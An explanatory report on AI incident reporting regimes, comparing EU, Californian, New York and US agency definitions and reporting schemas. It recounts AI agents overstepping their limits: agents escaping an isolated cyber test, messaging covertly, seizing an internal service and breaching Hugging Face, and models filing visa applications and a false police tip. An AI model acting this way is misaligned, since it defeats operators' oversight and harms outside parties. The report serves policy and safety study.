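# Linking AI regulators, incident databases and safety research through shared incident reporting

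## What a shared AI incident reporting system would connect

AI incident reporting is the practice of recording events in which an AI system causes harm, or comes close to it, and getting the record to people who can act on it. The practice exists because developers can test a system before release only for the failures they think of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that other failures appear in real use, when people attack the system, use it in ways nobody planned for, or trigger behaviour that never appeared in the laboratory. The field is young, and in 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, still called "AI incident" an "emerging term".

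After an AI incident, information about it tends to be spread across several organizations. A regulator may have a form, a public database may have a few press articles, and the developer may have the logs. Proposals for shared reporting aim to connect these records without necessarily merging them. Each organization keeps its own files, and common rules let them exchange reports and interpret them the same way. This is usually called interoperability.

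### Who holds what

Regulators, unlike database editors and outside researchers, can fine companies for failing to report incidents. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of between 2 and 15 days for reporting the most serious incidents. California's 2025 law SB 53 created a channel for reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The law also protects whistleblowers and sets a civil penalty that the Attorney General can enforce (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers and the public can file confidential reports.

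Regulators seem to lack incident reports. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, looks at how the public learned of that year's incidents. The news came from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that rogue agents had breached, and government testers, although several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. GovAI infers that the laws have important gaps. That is probably right, but the evidence is indirect. Confidential filings would not show up in the news, so regulators may know more than they publish.

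American authorities are trying to expand incident reporting. In October 2026, three federal agencies (the standards agency NIST, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency, or NSA) published voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train and test advanced AI agents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the channels this guidance opens for reporting incidents and close calls to the agencies. A month later, California's governor released recommendations for expanding incident reporting in his state, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

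Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that agencies could use their existing powers to address many of the problems a reporting system uncovers, so more reports would not necessarily require more regulators. A review of those powers would also show where nobody has the authority to act.

Public databases cover a wider range of incidents than regulators do, because they take cases from many countries and sectors, whether or not anyone has a legal duty to report them. The AI Incident Database (AIID) accepts submissions from anyone and ranks submitters on a leaderboard to encourage more. The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also takes submissions from the public. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor scans reputable news media for reports of AI-related harm.

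All three therefore contain mainly incidents that are already public. AIAAIC makes this part of its definition of an incident, which is an event that "becomes public". If a developer notices a failure, fixes it and tells nobody, none of the three is likely to have a record of it. When an event does make the news, the article will rarely include the model version, the system's permissions or the log entries that someone would need to work out the cause.

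Developers hold that material. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of monitoring at AI companies: automatic classifiers screen a system's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower checks follow on whatever the classifiers flag, and other tools periodically scan stored logs. These layers still miss many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

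Developers don't always find out about incidents quickly, either. In July 2026 a model made by the AI company Anthropic sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department. According to Hoefer, Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained about the delay. It appears that for about two months nobody connected the tip the police had received with the logs Anthropic held.

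Safety researchers outside the companies have the skills to study such logs, but they depend on the companies for access. METR, one such group, evaluates advanced AI models and has documented dozens of incidents across the major developers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

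### Incident, hazard, near miss and flaw

An invented example helps to keep four basic terms apart. Say a hospital uses an AI tool to rank emergency patients by urgency.

- A flaw is a weakness in an AI system that could lead to an incident, whether or not one has happened. The tool underrates chest pain in women.
- A hazard, in the OECD's usage, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The hospital switches the tool on in a busy ward and has nobody check its rankings.
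- A near miss is an event that caused no harm but could foreseeably have done so. The tool sends a woman with a heart attack to the back of the queue, and a passing nurse overrules it.
- An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm. No nurse passes, and treatment comes too late.

The last two cases involve the same flaw and the same hazard and differ only in what the nurse did, which is why many people want near misses recorded. Existing definitions of an incident differ on whether to include them. AIID counts a "near harm event" as an incident and AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm, while the OECD and the EU AI Act limit the word to events where harm has happened.

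The US agencies use a different test. They define a control incident as one in which an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools) takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. Hoefer's example is an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice page failed to load, so the model went to the live State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. This is hard to call an incident under a definition that requires harm, but it looks very much like a control incident.

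Even with an agreed definition of an incident, people would still have to decide how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or a model that causes harm in many places, should count as one incident or many.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

The counting problem is acute in the case discussed throughout the following sections. In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how good its models were at cyberattack, in an environment that it meant to seal off from the internet. It had switched off certain safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.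 The agents were trying to pass their test, and OpenAI describes their actions as unintended.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) give this sequence:

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI observes an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules |
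| June 27 | A monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert; staff trace it to a cyber evaluation and advise that the run need not stop |
| July 5–7 | After another alert, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal service; it takes the service offline, and cyber evaluations resume on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, having detected the intrusion earlier that week, discloses it and says it has told law enforcement; it does not know which model was behind the attack |
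| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | A new alert at OpenAI points to unexpected model behaviour, with no visible link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence of the link, informs Hugging Face and begins containment |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its part in public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

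Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack five days before OpenAI, whose agents had carried it out. The two companies' investigations connected on July 20, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its own clean-up.

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. The August report acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

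METR investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

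METR could count them because OpenAI gave outside investigators access, on terms that OpenAI largely set. Three investigators spent six days in all at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period studied as July 7 to 13. METR says OpenAI set the window at June 26 to July 13, but that nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the basic terms of the engagement, though METR states that, except where its report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. According to the news site Mission Local, the investigators also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI had acted properly given what it knew and when.

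METR discloses that it took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. It also says it worried while drafting that its report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in. It had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that it calls often unreliable, but the agent counts are probably about right because METR had a copy of the main message board. Outsiders have little evidence about the warnings of May and June beyond what OpenAI chose to publish.

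### Four levels at which a link can fail

The European Interoperability Framework, which the European Commission drew up to help public administrations exchange data, divides interoperability into four levels: technical, semantic, organisational and legal. A link between two bodies has to work at all four.

The technical level concerns whether one computer system can receive and open what another sends. Suppose a regulator stores its reports as scanned documents and a public database accepts only entries typed into set fields. Someone would have to retype each report, and most would probably never be added to the database.

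Semantic interoperability means that both sides give the same words the same meaning. The European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's "end date", which Sidhu and colleagues point out is not formally defined. For the Hugging Face intrusion, it could be July 13, when the compromise ended; July 20, when OpenAI began containment; or July 25, when OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. Two companies could interpret the field differently in good faith. Their files would still transfer perfectly, but any comparison of how long incidents last would be wrong.

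The organisational level concerns whether anyone has the job of passing a report on and acting on it. Between July 16 and July 20, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack by AI agents, and OpenAI had the records of those agents. The two companies were in contact, but about OpenAI's data as a customer. There seems to have been no routine for a developer to promptly check its own test runs when it hears of an attack by unknown agents. Neither technology nor vocabulary prevented the companies from connecting the evidence with the records.

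Legal interoperability depends on whether the law allows one organization to share a report and another to use it. For example, a developer might file a confidential report through California's portal, on a form whose fields match AIID's. The state office could still lack the right to copy the report into a public database, and the developer may have written candidly because it was promised confidentiality.

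### The path of a report

Someone first has to decide whether an event meets the threshold for reporting. A California official told Mission Local that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53, but according to GovAI, OpenAI did notify the EU authorities.

The reporter then needs a format. OpenAI published its account as a blog post with dated updates, a conference talk and a 37-page report. All three are narrative, so a database editor would have to break them down into fields.

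Whoever reports an incident also needs to know whom to tell. Hugging Face could tell the police and the public, but not the agents' operator, because it did not know who that was. GovAI therefore asks for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its source.

Companies that report incidents also need protection, because an honest report could be used against them in court. It may describe what failed, what the engineers knew and when they knew it. Hoefer notes that this information would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, legal rules that limit penalties for companies that report early and candidly.

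Investigators can then look for causes, if the developer has kept the data. GovAI wants rules on what developers must preserve, and independent investigators for sufficiently serious cases. For the last stage, correcting the failure, GovAI wants developers to draw up plans, someone to check that they carry them out, and the lessons to be shared with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's August report contains a plan of action, but it was outside the scope of METR's investigation.

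## Deciding which events must be reported

As of December 2026, a large AI developer that sells in Europe and works in California has to check five texts to decide whether an event must be reported: the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the definitions that three US agencies published in October. The same event can qualify under one text but not another, mostly because the texts differ on whether harm must have occurred.

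### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 3(49) of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

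Each item describes harm that has already happened, so near misses don't count.

The duty to report comes from *Article 73* of the EU AI Act and applies to providers of high-risk AI systems. Providers are companies that develop or commission such a system and put it on the EU market under their own name. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification. The provider reports to the market surveillance authority (the national product regulator) of the country where the incident occurred, and national authorities must then notify the European Commission.

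A provider must report as soon as it has established a link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must also report within a fixed number of days of becoming aware of the incident: 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" of EU law protecting individuals, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. The deadline can also be counted from the day the deployer (the organization using the system) becomes aware, so a hospital that is slow to tell its supplier could leave the supplier with several fewer days to report.

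When an AI system is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. If the invented hospital tool that underrates chest pain in women counts as a medical device, a resulting death would fall under the medical-device rules, while the possible sex discrimination would need an Article 73 report. Accounts of the same failure could then end up in separate files.

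### Whether Article 73 applies yet

The European Commission's *AI Act Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for the duty to report serious incidents. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the "Digital Omnibus". *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, gives the new dates for high-risk obligations as December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

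The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the duty to report has formally applied since August 2, 2026.

Article 73 probably has almost nothing to apply to yet, because the EU postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act covers high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. So a system that goes on sale in December 2026 seems to be outside the Act until such a change. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate 2030 deadline. This is an inference from how the articles fit together, and a regulator might read them differently. But a provider that filed no Article 73 reports before December 2027 would have a reasonable defence.

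The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model, it will generally report to the EU's AI Office. So will providers of high-risk systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the regulator in the provider's home country.

### General-purpose models in the EU

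A separate duty covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk". The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explains that Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of these models to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice, whose Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), signatories must report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that. They must also watch media reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents involving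 their models, and give users and other outsiders a way to report. That makes the Code one of the few legal instruments that connect public databases with developers' own reporting.

The Code covers more stages of a model's life than Article 73 does. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal, the Code's Commitment 9 applies throughout a model's lifecycle, not only after release. An accident during a test can therefore qualify if it causes one of the harms.

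### California and New York

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition, which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them out of the company, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
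- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

The statute sets a high threshold for "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Only the deception trigger can apply before anyone is harmed.

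The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) describes how the law works. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Frontier developers must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million face penalties of up to $1 million per violation and must also send the office a summary every three months of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

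New York's RAISE Act originally had its own definition, which required 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The amended act uses California's definition, so the two states now require developers to report the same incidents, but by different deadlines. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours and its start date as January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 no developer has to report to New York yet.

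AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois alongside California and New York as having enacted rules on incident reporting. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could override those rules. The version described in *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* would displace state rules on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting for frontier developers.

### Control incidents and control near misses

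The US agencies' practices of October 16, 2026 are voluntary, but they cover many events that the laws leave out. The National Law Review gives the full wording. An "SI control incident" (SI is super intelligence, the US administration's term for advanced AI) requires one or more agents to take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

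Neither definition mentions harm, so a database that uses one of them could record different events as near misses than a database that defines incidents by harm. Suppose an agent in a sealed test finds a way onto the internet, looks around and does no damage. Under a harm-based definition, that is at most a near miss. For the US agencies, it is probably a full control incident, and a near miss would be a case where the agent found the gap but a second barrier stopped it.

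"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies treat an agent as instructed if an attacker plants text that tricks it into misbehaving (a prompt injection), or if its model has a deliberately planted backdoor. This excludes ordinary hacking, in which the AI system is the target of an attack and not its source. A company may therefore have to investigate before it knows which kind of report to file, because an agent that obeyed a hidden instruction and one that acted on its own can cause similar damage.

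The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate agents on long tasks with little human supervision, though companies that deploy agents can use the practices too.

| Text | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Near misses? | Training, testing and internal use? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | National market surveillance authority; for some providers, the EU AI Office | 2, 10 or 15 days from awareness | No | Mostly no; the system must be on the market | Formally applies, probably with no practical effect before December 2027 |
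| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, by severity | No | Yes | In effect; voluntary way to meet a binding duty |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Only deception that raises catastrophic risk | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | In force |
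| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developer | State authorities | 72 hours | Same as California | Same as California | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| US agencies' practices | Organizations that train or evaluate AI agents | Centres at NIST and the NSA | No binding deadline | Yes | Yes | Voluntary |

### Four events, and when their clocks start

Three dates matter for each event: when it happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told someone.

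| Event (2026) | Happened | Developer detected it | Developer notified others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Hugging Face on July 20, the public on July 21 |
| Anthropic's model files 20 visa applications | May and August | By October | The government and the public, by October |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | July | Late September | Police in early October |

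The Hugging Face intrusion is the hardest to classify. SB 53's triggers for stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and nobody has reported either. The known damage also seems far below the catastrophic threshold. The remaining possible trigger is deception, because the agents communicated over an unsanctioned message board during a test of their hacking ability. SB 53 exempts deception only in tests designed to elicit it, so OpenAI might not have been able to rely on that exemption. But someone would still have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI itself, and that this demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

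California officials put the event below the threshold, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considers that gap in the law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI's notice to the EU authorities, which GovAI mentions, doesn't establish whether the event was a serious incident under EU law, because a company may notify out of caution. The event clearly meets the US agencies' definition of a control incident, but they published that definition three months later.

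It's also unclear when a 15-day limit would have started for OpenAI, which knew of the breach by July 17 but didn't know of its own agents' part in it until July 20. The limit would expire on August 1 if counted from the first date and on August 4 if counted from the second. The difference is small here, but it would matter much more if a developer took months to recognize its own agents. A rule could avoid the problem by saying exactly what the developer has to be aware of before the 15 days start.

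The visa applications on the live State Department site look like a control incident, but they almost certainly didn't have to be reported under any of the laws because they harmed nobody. Under SB 53's approach, the reporting deadline would have run from when Anthropic discovered the filings, not from the first filings in May. If Anthropic had caught and corrected the problem in May, the August filings might not have happened.

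The result is much the same for the false tip to the Philadelphia police. The agencies list unauthorized communication with outside parties among their examples of control incidents, so the tip would count as one. It meets none of SB 53's triggers unless it led to an injury. Most of the delay that police complained about came before the deadlines in most of these rules would start to run. If New York's 72 hours ran from detection, Anthropic could have met the deadline or only narrowly missed it, and the police would still have waited about two months.

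The main question about the fourth event, OpenAI's access to an Australian Medicare portal, is whether the rules cover an event in Australia. Under Article 73, reports go to the EU country where the incident occurred, but this one occurred outside the EU. SB 53 applies to the developer wherever the event takes place, but access to a portal, without injury or catastrophic damage, would not normally meet its definition. If it did, the reporting deadline would be counted from when OpenAI discovered the access. None of these five texts requires a developer to tell the Australian government, although the US practices advise companies to notify parties whose systems their agents compromised.

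None of the laws' deadlines runs from the day of the event. That's understandable, since a company cannot report what it doesn't know, but it means that weak monitoring postpones the duty to report. As one remedy, OpenAI wants SB 53 to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The monitoring would look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

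That wording closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion. It would probably miss the visa applications and the police tip, because the models used channels open to the public. GovAI recommends broader mandatory reporting that covers incidents models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.

### Should near misses be mandatory?

GovAI also wants the mandatory regimes to include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them in its working definition of an incident, and says incident information is used to improve systems, spot new risks, evaluate safety measures and estimate risks for insurance. Near misses can serve all of these purposes before anyone is hurt. Hoefer adds that a collection of them could show which safeguards catch failures and which alarming test results rarely lead to harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature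 high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

The Hugging Face intrusion gives a more concrete argument, because OpenAI had warnings before it. Suppose a law had required reports of both control incidents and control near misses:

- For the agent that reached the internet against the rules in late May, a report would have been due by mid-June, even with a 15-day limit.
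- For the alert of June 27, a 15-day limit would have expired on July 12, when the attack was already under way, and a 72-hour limit on June 30.
- For the takeover of an internal service, which OpenAI found between July 5 and 7, a 15-day limit would have expired between July 20 and 22, after the attack. A 72-hour limit would have expired between July 8 and 10, at most three days before it began.

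So the deadline matters as well as the definition. Even a fast report would have helped only if somebody at the regulator had read it, understood it and acted within days. The duty might not have produced a report, because OpenAI says its incident leaders did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July. A law can't easily make people report a warning they haven't recognized, so requiring them to look for such warnings would probably have helped more.

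However, reporting every near miss could produce too many reports, because agents run constantly and constantly hit barriers. If a developer runs ten million agent tasks a month and a control blocks a forbidden action in one of every 10,000, that company alone would have 1,000 possible near misses a month. A small regulator could not read them all properly, and an important one might wait behind hundreds of blocked web requests. Developers already face a version of this problem internally. Sidhu and colleagues describe the considerable overhead of having staff sort and check large numbers of monitoring alerts.

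A broad duty to report would also burden companies, especially smaller ones, because engineers who write up trivial events have less time to fix serious ones. It could even produce worse information if companies respond by monitoring less closely or writing vague reports. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) already see an incentive for some organizations to avoid reporting under the RAISE Act, and suggest infrastructure that reduces the burden of reporting.

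The objection is strong against a duty to report every near miss individually, but much weaker against a narrower duty. A law could require prompt reports only when an agent has defeated at least one real barrier and could have reached people or systems outside the company. Developers could report all other near misses as counts by type in a periodic summary. Large developers already send California quarterly summaries about internal use, which could include these counts. The narrow test would probably have covered all three of the warnings inside OpenAI, since they involved agents breaking a rule or taking over a system, but it would exclude most of the 1,000 blocked actions in the example.

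Under this approach, someone has to judge quickly whether an event could have reached the outside world, and a company under pressure will be tempted to decide that it couldn't. Regulators would therefore have to check a sample of the events that went into the summaries.

### Incidents with several systems

All of these texts are easiest to apply when one company runs one system that does one harmful thing. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticizes the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 for assuming that incidents take this form. Its examples include pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose without any explicit agreement, and the 2010 "Flash Crash", when automated trading systems triggered one another and nearly a trillion dollars of market value disappeared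 within minutes.

Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of establishing cause. Article 3(49) covers harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly", so on its face it could include harm where the system was one of several causes. In practice, though, Article 73 relies on a provider to establish a link between its own system and the harm. If two companies' systems interact, each company has only its own logs, and may see normal behaviour in them and conclude that it has nothing to report.

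Some harms are also hard to fit into the list. When millions of drivers each pay a little more for fuel, that is a real harm, but it is hard to count as serious harm to property, and harder still to fit under any other item. Harm that builds up through many small steps is also difficult to classify. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention a cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group split its work into innocuous-looking tasks for the Claude model. They argue that no single task would clearly have been reportable under the draft. The attack wouldn't be a control incident either, because the attackers were giving the instructions.

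The US definition works well for a case like the attack on Hugging Face. It refers to "one or more" agents, so the roughly 700 agents involved can count as a single control incident, and one company held the records for all of them. How the definition applies is less clear when agents from different companies interact. If one company's agent persuades another's to exceed its limits, the persuading agent might count as an "adversarial source". The second agent would then have acted on instructions, and its operator could conclude that no control incident had occurred.

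Letting outsiders report would help here, because someone who suffers the combined effect may notice it before either company does. Fernández Ashman and colleagues found that the draft guidance had no structured way for users, researchers or civil society groups to report, and no clear link to the Commission's work on a tool for whistleblowers. A regulator that received a report from each company could compare them if each report identified the other system involved.

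### Models without a large developer behind them

California's reporting duty depends on how much computing power went into training a model. This is a reasonable way to identify the few companies at the frontier, but smaller models can also do harm. Matias and Zhang cite June 2026 work at the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. They also report that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded tools were for use in unconstrained environments.

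The original developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often cannot see what goes wrong because any logs are on the user's machine. Matias and Zhang therefore want the criteria for regulation to include an agent's autonomy, the tools it can use and the setting in which people deploy it. They also want the duty to report to cover the whole supply chain, from the laboratory that trained a model to the companies that adapt, host and deploy it.

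The EU's approach to high-risk systems already does some of this, because it depends on a system's purpose rather than the amount of computing used to build it. A small company that builds a biometric identification product on an open model would be the provider and would have to report once the rules take effect. However, extending this approach to all agents would increase the number of potential reporters from a few laboratories to many thousands of businesses, some with no safety staff. Starting with companies that host agents or sell them for sensitive uses would be more realistic, since they are easier to find and more likely to keep logs.

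None of this would make a criminal who downloads a model and releases a worm report it. The first person to notice would be the owner of an infected machine, and it would look to them like an ordinary cyberattack.

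## Writing a report that other databases can read

A company that reports an incident has to describe it in a particular format. Public bodies and researchers have proposed several formats, or schemas, each with its own list of fields. The lists overlap, but a report that is complete in one schema can leave important fields empty in another.

### The main formats

The OECD wanted a format that any country could use, for voluntary or mandatory reporting. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, gathered 88 possible criteria from four existing resources, including AIID and the OECD's portal for product recalls, and kept 29. Only seven are mandatory:

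- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system relates to the incident
- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

The other 22 fields are optional, including the date, the country, the name of the system and the people affected. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, and a bystander may not know when the incident happened or which system was responsible. Perset and colleagues expect some organizations to make more fields mandatory in their own forms.

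The European Commission's *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) is a draft template that resembles a form for faulty products. It has fields for the system's registration number in the EU database, serial and batch numbers, and software and firmware versions. Another field is for when the "manufacturer" became aware that the incident was reportable, which suggests that the template was adapted from a form for physical goods. The company also states whether it has already reported the incident elsewhere, and under which law, so a regulator can find the related file.

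The Commission published a second template, for general-purpose models with systemic risk, on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The law firm act legal lists nine items that a provider must report. An initial report contains seven of them: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the company's response, and its recommendations to the authorities. The other two, a root cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, can come later. Those patterns may include data on near misses, so near misses can reach the AI Office even though they don't trigger a report themselves.

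The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published its proposal in January 2025. Sidhu and colleagues describe it as a set of standard components for a reporting form: the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organizations affected, and the surrounding context. CSET asks for more technical documents than the others, including model cards (developers' standard descriptions of their models). It also asks how often a harm occurs and whether anyone can remedy it.

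Sidhu and colleagues published their own template in July 2026 as a starting point for harmonizing the others. Reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system visibly did in one field and suspected causes in another, which should keep readers from mistaking early guesses for observations. The template defines the "end date" as the day the system returned to normal functioning. The model's name and version are mandatory and seem to have no "unknown" option, which is a weakness because users and third parties can also file reports and will often know neither.

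| Format | Dates | System | Causes | People affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | First known occurrence | Name and version, developer or deployer | Six categories, plus text | Groups such as children or workers; number affected |
| Commission, high-risk systems | Start, end, detection, awareness that it is reportable | EU registration number, versions, serial and batch numbers | Text; root causes in the final report | Number of users |
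| Commission, general-purpose models | Start and end, or best approximations | The model | Chain of events, then a root cause analysis | Victim or affected group |
| CSET | Timeline | Technical data, including model cards | Detailed categories | People and organizations affected |
| Sidhu and colleagues | Start, detection and end | Model name and version, repeated for each system | Text, plus a checklist | Users and non-users, counted separately |

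The last column matters most for comparing harms. In the hospital example, the triage tool's users are the nurses and doctors, not the woman whose heart attack it underrates. If she died, the provider would tick "death" on the high-risk template but could truthfully enter zero for the number of users affected. A database that totalled that field across reports would miss most of the patients, job applicants and passers-by whom AI systems harm.

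A different problem with the OECD's causes is that "Overreliance and intentional misuse" is a single category. It covers both a doctor who trusts a wrong suggestion and someone who uses a security camera's facial recognition on people without their consent. These cases need very different remedies, but a reader could tell them apart only from the text beside the tick box.

The formats serve different purposes, so none is best overall. The OECD's works for a member of the public with a newspaper article, while the high-risk template helps a regulator check a deadline and find a product. But the draft high-risk template has a small fault that could make the deadline harder to check. It asks for the "date and time" of detection in a format with no room for the time, which could matter when the deadline is two days.

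### Whether several taxonomies can coexist

Public databases also sort incidents into categories. AIID hosts several sets of categories, or taxonomies, and Sidhu and colleagues divide them by what they classify:

- **CSET's harm taxonomy** separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. The triage death would be a tangible harm to health.
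- **Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF)** covers what the system was for, what technology it used and what went wrong technically. Editors mark each label as "known" or "potential". For the triage tool, they might enter biased training data as a potential failure until someone has looked at the data.
- **The MIT causal taxonomy** covers whether a human or an AI system caused the event, whether it was intentional, and when it happened.
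- **The MIT domain taxonomy** has seven domains and 24 subdomains of risk. The triage tool could reasonably go under discrimination or under system failures.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that having many taxonomies is useful, but having many legal definitions causes friction. One incident record can be classified under several taxonomies, each covering a different question about the incident. Legal definitions determine who has to report, so somebody must eventually reconcile conflicting ones.

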